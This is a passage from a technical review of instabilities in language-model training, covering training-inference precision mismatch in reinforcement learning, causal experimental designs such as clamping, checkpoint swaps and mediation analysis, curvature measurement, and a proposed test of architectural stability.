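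They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths questions that it could already answer 20% to 80% of the time, so a reliable method should approach 100% accuracy. With GRPO in BF16, accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. FP16 runs reached about 99%.

Switching both programs to FP16 also makes the gradients more accurate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch. A more informative run kept the trainer in BF16 and changed only the sampler, to FP32. Training became fully stable, though sampling took nearly three times as long. BF16 gradients alone were therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

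FP16 doesn't always help. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on a broader set of maths questions, and it collapsed in FP16 much as it had in BF16. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small. They conclude that the mismatch depends on how the optimisation proceeds as well as on precision, and suggest that training may move the weights into sharper regions that amplify rounding errors.

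Their remedy is to start halving the learning rate some time after answers suddenly become longer. The 4-billion-parameter model's answers lengthened at around step 110. Runs that began halving at step 125 or 204 stayed stable, while one that began at step 250 eventually collapsed. Like any cut in the learning rate, this remedy doesn't show whether sharper regions or the mismatch caused the failure.

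### A sampler that matches the trainer

The most direct test removes the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM, a widely used sampler, in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that makes one update per batch and doesn't clip.

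| Sampler | Final training reward | Final score on AIME 2024 (maths) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run reached a reward of 0.574 before deteriorating after step 280. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, VeXact also stayed stable with all three seeds tested.

This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause collapse. The developers say it was the only difference between the runs. For that to be true, the trainer must have used the same low-level programs in both runs, because the developers had to adapt the trainer as well as the sampler to get exact agreement.

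The test also shows that a common monitor can miss the failure. In one GRPO run with vLLM, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the measured distance between the trainer's old and new policies stayed close to that of the stable run. The monitor compared only the trainer's own policies, so it couldn't detect a difference between the trainer's policy and the sampler's.

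A mismatch can also arise because the sampler has old weights. Many systems let the trainer continue while the sampler generates answers, and copy the new weights to the sampler only occasionally. Li and colleagues tested the two sources of mismatch separately while training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. One sampler used FP8, a very coarse number format, and another kept its initial weights throughout. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training without a deliberate mismatch.

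| Correction | FP8 sampler | Sampler with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Subtract the average drift | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Subtract the drift and reweight tokens by p/q, up to 2 | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Subtracting the drift was enough to correct for rounding errors but not for old weights. The mismatch from rounding stayed near 0.02 nats per token, while the mismatch from old weights grew with every update. Li and colleagues describe this growth as a feedback loop in which a biased update widens the gap between trainer and sampler, and the wider gap makes the next update more biased. Near the starting point, each step multiplies part of the accumulated change by 1 − ηλ, the same factor as for gradient descent on a parabola. Here λ can be negative, which makes the factor greater than 1, so that part of the change grows at any learning rate until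 the sampler gets new weights.

A constant rounding mismatch seems to contradict *Beyond Precision*, where the mismatch rose sharply at around step 300 even though the trainer made only one update per batch and the sampler's weights were not old. Qi and colleagues also saw it grow before every collapse. Li and colleagues probably didn't see this growth because they deliberately ended their runs before collapse, after only 40 steps. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with VeXact at the original learning rate would show whether the growing mismatch caused the failure that FP16 didn't prevent. If the model still collapsed with identical probabilities in both programs, something else in the optimisation would have to be the cause.

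## Experiments that separate causes from symptoms

Comparing training runs can show that a change prevents a failure, but it rarely shows how. To identify the mechanism, researchers have to intervene inside a run, for example by exchanging part of its state with another run or by holding one quantity fixed. Few studies of training failures have done this, and some of the most useful experimental designs come from research on how models learn when they train normally.

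### Matched runs

Matched runs that differ in one component measure that component's total effect. With enough seeds, they can show that the component contributes to a failure at the settings tested, but they can't separate its effects, such as the two ways pre-norm might help.

Changing two components together is a common mistake, as in the MIST run that combined pre-norm with a lower β₂. Separate runs with each change alone would show whether both were needed. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* also reports that the spread of the largest eigenvalues of the feed-forward weights collapsed immediately after a spike. Because of that timing, the collapse is more likely a symptom of the spike than its cause.

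Using the same seed for two runs doesn't remove chance from the comparison, because the runs drift apart after the first update that differs. Suppose three of five runs fail with one architecture and none of five with another. If the architectures were equally reliable, all three failures would still occur with the first architecture one time in 12. A few successful runs are also weak evidence that an architecture is stable. An architecture that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure, which is the same chance that one failing 95% of the time has of getting through a single run.

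### Exchanging weights and optimizer memory

Restarting training with the weights from one checkpoint and the optimizer's running averages from another can show which of the two makes the run vulnerable. The 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* would suit this test because its engineers had two versions of the checkpoint at step 199,500, an original that usually led to a spike and a later one that did not. The table shows which combinations the engineers have already run, assuming the restarts used the same batches.

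| Weights | Averages from the original version | Averages from the later version |
|---|---|---|
| From the original version | Usually spiked | Not tested |
| From the later version | Not tested | No spike |

If training spiked with the original weights but not with the later ones, whichever set of averages was used, the vulnerability would lie in the weights. If neither mixed state produced a spike, the failure would require both the original weights and the original averages. Each combination needs several restarts, because even the original one once passed the critical step without a spike.

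The exchange can mislead because it creates a state no ordinary run would reach. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rewrote a checkpoint's weights without changing the function the model computed, then continued training for 2,500 steps. The result depended on how AdamW's averages were handled. When they were reset, the rewritten model ended with a perplexity 0.277 higher than a control whose averages were also reset. Keeping the averages and transforming them along with the weights reduced the gap to 0.058.

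Resetting the averages also came with a new warm-up and learning-rate schedule, so comparing the reset and preserved runs would not separate the effects of the two changes. Each mixed state needs a control made by the same procedure. For the two versions of step 199,500, engineers could exchange the averages of two safe checkpoints that are about as far apart as those versions. If that also caused spikes, the exchange itself would be harmful.

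Switching between optimizers is harder. Muon, for example, doesn't keep the second-moment estimate that AdamW needs. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) builds a substitute from Muon's momentum and fresh gradients, but warns that it doesn't reproduce the averages AdamW would have accumulated. A spike after such a switch could come from the substitute.

In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained one-layer transformers from different seeds to add or multiply modulo 59. The networks grokked, meaning they started to generalise long after memorising their training examples. Truong treated all of a network's weights as one long vector, combined the length of one network's vector with the direction of another's, and continued training.

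In all 40 combinations, the final solution resembled that of the network whose direction was used. This is not very surprising, because a network with B's direction and A's length is network B multiplied by a constant. In the more useful control, a random direction at the same angle from A's direction led to neither network's solution, so the size of the change alone could not explain the result.

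Truong also moved A's direction towards B's in small steps while keeping A's length. For addition, the outcome switched 24% to 30% of the way there when A's weights were large, but only 64% to 89% of the way when they were small. The same transplant can therefore have different effects in different recipients. This conclusion held when Truong transplanted Adam's averages instead of resetting them. But the networks with smaller weights were closer to grokking, so their progress may explain the difference better than the size of their weights.

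### Holding a quantity fixed throughout training

To test whether a quantity helps cause a failure or only precedes it, researchers can hold that quantity fixed during training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call this method clamping. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), they used it to study how a model learns when it trains normally. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier token like the current one and copies what followed it. Models often acquire such heads suddenly, with a sharp drop in loss.

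The team trained a two-layer transformer on sequences with two labelled images and a third image to label. For a long time the model guessed between the two labels, and then the loss fell almost to zero. The researchers suspected that several parts had to develop together. A loss with three parameters, simplified from theirs, shows why this could produce a sudden drop:

L = ½(1 − abc)²

With very small steps, a grows at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three parameters start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, so the loss stays nearly flat until they have all grown. If b and c are fixed at 1, the rate becomes 1 − a, which starts at 0.9 and shrinks smoothly. This removes the plateau, which came from the interaction between the parameters.

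Clamping had a similar effect in the transformer. When the researchers forced a second-layer head to attend to the correct label, the model only had to learn to copy it, and the loss fell smoothly from the start. When they instead supplied ideal first-layer outputs, the loss still dropped suddenly, but after about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. They concluded that three interacting parts produced the original drop.

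This structure had not shown up when the team took checkpoints from a normal run, gave each one perfect attention and measured the loss. Copying still seemed to appear suddenly, because it had developed alongside the other parts during that run. Even intervening at every checkpoint gives only correlational evidence about learning if the training itself was undisturbed.

The choice of what to clamp also matters. Singh and colleagues froze the first layer at its final weights from another run. The second layer learned much faster if that run had started from the same initial weights, because networks that start from different weights place the same information in different directions of the residual stream. Fixing the activations instead avoided this problem. Removing heads after training was also misleading. The strongest second-layer head could reach 98% accuracy alone, but removing any single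 head in that layer lowered accuracy by at most about 1% because the others could replace it.

Some experiments on training failures already work like clamping. Lion and colleagues fixed the row lengths of matrices trained with Muon, and μ-centering keeps the mean output embedding at zero. If a failure disappears when a quantity is clamped, the failure may have required that quantity to change. But clamping can also change the effective learning rate or remove something useful.

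A more careful version would make the quantity follow the values recorded in a stable run. The reverse experiment would impose a failing run's values on a stable one. If the stable run then failed, those values would be enough to cause the failure in that model. Wortsman and colleagues came close to this reverse experiment when they rescaled attention logits to chosen sizes.

The main obstacle is compute. The runs by Singh and colleagues took about seven minutes each on a 2018 laptop. They estimate that a clamped iteration takes about three times as much compute as a measurement at a saved checkpoint, because it includes a backward pass. Clamping a large language model from the start would require another full training run. Starting the clamp shortly before an expected failure would take much less compute.

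### Mediation analysis

Clamping can show whether an intermediate step matters. Mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define this indirect effect for a component of a trained model as the average of

Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Here x is the original input, x′ is an altered input, M(x) is the component's value for input x, and Y is the outcome. The formula keeps the input at x but gives the component the value it would have had under x′. For a training failure, x could be the choice of optimizer, M the size of the rounding errors, and Y whether the run fails.

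The following numbers are invented. Suppose researchers train a model with either AdamW or SGD on the output layer, and with that layer in either BF16 or FP32. They run 20 seeds for each of the four combinations and count the failures.

| Optimizer on the output layer | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| SGD | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

AdamW adds 80 percentage points of risk in BF16 but only 5 in FP32, so 75 of the 80 points depend on low precision. With 20 seeds per combination, the standard error of the 75-point estimate is about 10 points. BF16 adds no risk under SGD, so the 75 points require both AdamW and BF16 and should not be attributed to BF16 alone.

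Concluding that rounding errors are the intermediate step takes further assumptions:

- Switching to FP32 prevents failures only by reducing the rounding errors in question. If it also preserves small weight updates that BF16 would lose, some of the 75 points may belong to that route.
- The remaining errors in FP32 are too small to matter.
- The four groups differ in nothing else that affects failure. If AdamW has a badly chosen learning rate and SGD a well-chosen one, the comparison partly measures tuning.

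The 75 points also differ slightly from the indirect effect in the formula. Measuring that effect would require giving AdamW runs rounding errors as large as those in SGD runs, but FP32 removes nearly all of the error. The two results should be close if the errors under SGD are harmless.

The split applies only to the settings tested. At a much higher learning rate, all the AdamW runs might fail in both formats, and precision would seem irrelevant. At a much lower rate, none might fail. Settings where some runs fail and others don't are the most informative. In their precision experiment, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested three of the four combinations with five seeds each, but all five runs of each combination had the same outcome.

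### Measuring curvature in large models

Several explanations predict that curvature rises before the loss does, but few researchers have been able to check this in large models. Measuring curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian requires second derivatives, which fast attention implementations usually can't compute. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier studies used models with about 10 million parameters.

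Their alternative needs only the loss. They take the optimizer's next update and search for the critical learning rate η_c, the smallest rate at which this update would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is then

λ_c = 2/η_c

Suppose the loss still falls at a learning rate of 0.002 but rises at 0.004. The critical rate lies between these values, and repeatedly halving the interval narrows it down. If the search ends near 0.003, λ_c is about 667. The search usually takes five or six forward passes.

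The team applied this method to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness fell early in training and then rose through the rest of pretraining, which covered 4 trillion tokens. This suggests that progressive sharpening also occurs in large language models. But the learning rate was falling at the same time, and a lower learning rate raises the stability threshold. Because these runs included no intervention, the measurements can't show how much of the rise came from the falling learning rate.

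For AdamW, weight decay of strength γ changes the threshold on preconditioned curvature to

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

At η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, weight decay lowers the threshold only from 38,000 to 37,998, but it can still affect stability by changing the weights.

Critical sharpness measures curvature only along the update, so it can miss a steep direction. If 1% of a gradient's squared length lies along a direction with curvature 1,000 and the rest along directions with curvature 10, critical sharpness under plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss would be about 20. In full-batch tests on small networks, Kalra and colleagues found that critical sharpness stayed nearly constant early in training and then jumped to the threshold, while the largest eigenvalue had been rising all along. Critical sharpness takes less compute to measure than the largest eigenvalue, but it may give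 less warning of a spike.

This measurement is also close to a restatement of the failure, like the curvature along the gradient that Bai and colleagues tracked, so if it coincides with a spike, that is weak evidence about the cause. It is more informative before the spike, or when researchers use it to choose a smaller step and test whether the spike disappears.

A faulty update can even look like high curvature. On a parabola, critical sharpness equals

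ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀg

where Δ is the update before multiplication by the learning rate, H is the Hessian and g is the true gradient. If a rounding error halves the overlap Δᵀg but leaves the numerator unchanged, the measured sharpness doubles although the loss surface is the same. Researchers could detect this by repeating the search with an update computed in FP32. If the sharpness fell substantially, the problem would lie in the update, not the surface.

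### Features and circuits during training

Interpretability tools could show what a model loses when it fails, but researchers seem to have rarely used them for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a model's internal vectors from a small number of active features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that researchers commonly treat these features as the ones the model itself uses. A circuit is a small set of connected components, such as attention heads or features, that accounts for a particular behaviour.

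Studies that use sparse autoencoders, circuits or activation patching to explain a loss spike or divergence are hard to find. One of the closest is *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to models trained on model-generated data, but there the problem comes from the data rather than the optimizer or the arithmetic. The backward swap in the BF16 attention study is also close, but it replaces gradients instead of activations.

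Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should study training more. They say most interpretability work describes what a finished model computes but doesn't explain why that computation developed. They propose three increasingly demanding signs of progress: predicting a property before training ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces the desired result. They also warn that researchers can predict a property by fitting a curve without understanding its cause.

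The case from theory is similar. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls for a "learning mechanics" that makes testable numerical predictions about training. It notes that researchers can record every weight, gradient and activation, and it cites the edge of stability as a simple empirical law. Simon and colleagues hope that this theory and interpretability will support each other as physics and biology do. These are good reasons to try the tools, but neither paper offers evidence that features or circuits explain training failures.

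One use would be to study incomplete recovery, as after Marin's "Bad Spike". Researchers could compare features before and after such a spike to see which had vanished or changed. They would need a healthy branch from the same earlier checkpoint as a control, because features also change in ordinary training. If the damaged run had lost a feature, they could restore it by patching to test whether its absence explained the incomplete recovery.

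However, the results may be hard to trust. Méloux and colleagues measured the causal effects of individual connections in GPT-2 and found that the standard deviation of an effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With a popular approximation called edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. When they resampled the inputs and looked for circuits again, the average overlap was only 0.561, where 1 means identical circuits. At that level, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. Choosing a different method sometimes reduced the overlap to less than 0.1.

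An average can be useful even when results vary widely between inputs. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent inputs reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. Circuits can still be unstable because a cutoff decides which connections to include, and small errors move borderline connections in or out. It would therefore be safer to compare the average effects of components in healthy and failing runs than to compare lists of selected connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

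Another problem is that an attention head that behaves oddly in a failing run may have no clear counterpart in a healthy run with a different seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with five to 50 seeds for each, and matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of another model. In an eight-layer model, average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth.

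The same study found better agreement between seeds in the residual stream, but it measured similarity differently there, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Switching from Adam to AdamW made attention heads more similar between seeds in deeper models with almost no change in perplexity, which shows that the optimizer can affect how reproducible a model's internal workings are without much effect on performance.

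Comparing branches from one checkpoint avoids much of the matching problem. The branches start with identical heads and features, so researchers can track the same head or feature in both as one branch fails and the other recovers. They would still need to repeat the comparison with other seeds to learn whether the mechanism is general.

### Testing a claim of inherent stability

Consider the claim that architecture A is inherently more stable than architecture B because its attention logits stay small. A fair test should fix the following points before the main runs begin:

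1. Define stability as a number, such as the width of the range of usable learning rates. A rate should count as usable only if the final loss is close to that architecture's best, so that a run that quietly learns less also counts as a failure.
2. Give both architectures the same tuning budget, for example 30 trial runs each for warm-up, weight decay and β₂. Both should have the same added safeguards.
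3. Extend the learning rates upwards until both architectures fail. A range that stops earlier can't show which one has the higher limit.
4. Run both architectures with BF16 and FP32, and with at least two optimizers.
5. Use about 20 seeds per setting near the limit, where chance matters most. Count failed runs as well as spikes, because spikes within one run may not be independent. When *K2-Horizon*'s developers studied warning signs, they controlled for the number of recent spikes and the time since the last restart.
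6. Disturb both architectures at several points in training, with the same number of altered updates. Compare each disturbed run with an undisturbed copy from the same checkpoint, and check predictions as well as loss.
7. Block the proposed intermediate step. Keep B's attention logits at the sizes recorded in A, then impose B's logit sizes on A.

Even a small version of this experiment, with four learning rates near the limit, two number formats, two optimizers, two architectures and 20 seeds, requires 640 runs, not counting those for tuning and disturbances. So many runs are practical only for small models. Researchers could then use the results to predict the highest usable learning rate of a larger model and check the prediction with a few runs, as Wortsman and colleagues did for attention logits.

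The claim is wrong if B's usable range is at least as wide as A's after equal tuning. If A's advantage appears only in BF16 or with one optimizer, A may still be the better choice there, but its stability is not inherent. If B still fails at the same learning rates when its logits are held at A's level, small logits do not explain A's advantage, even if A is more stable.
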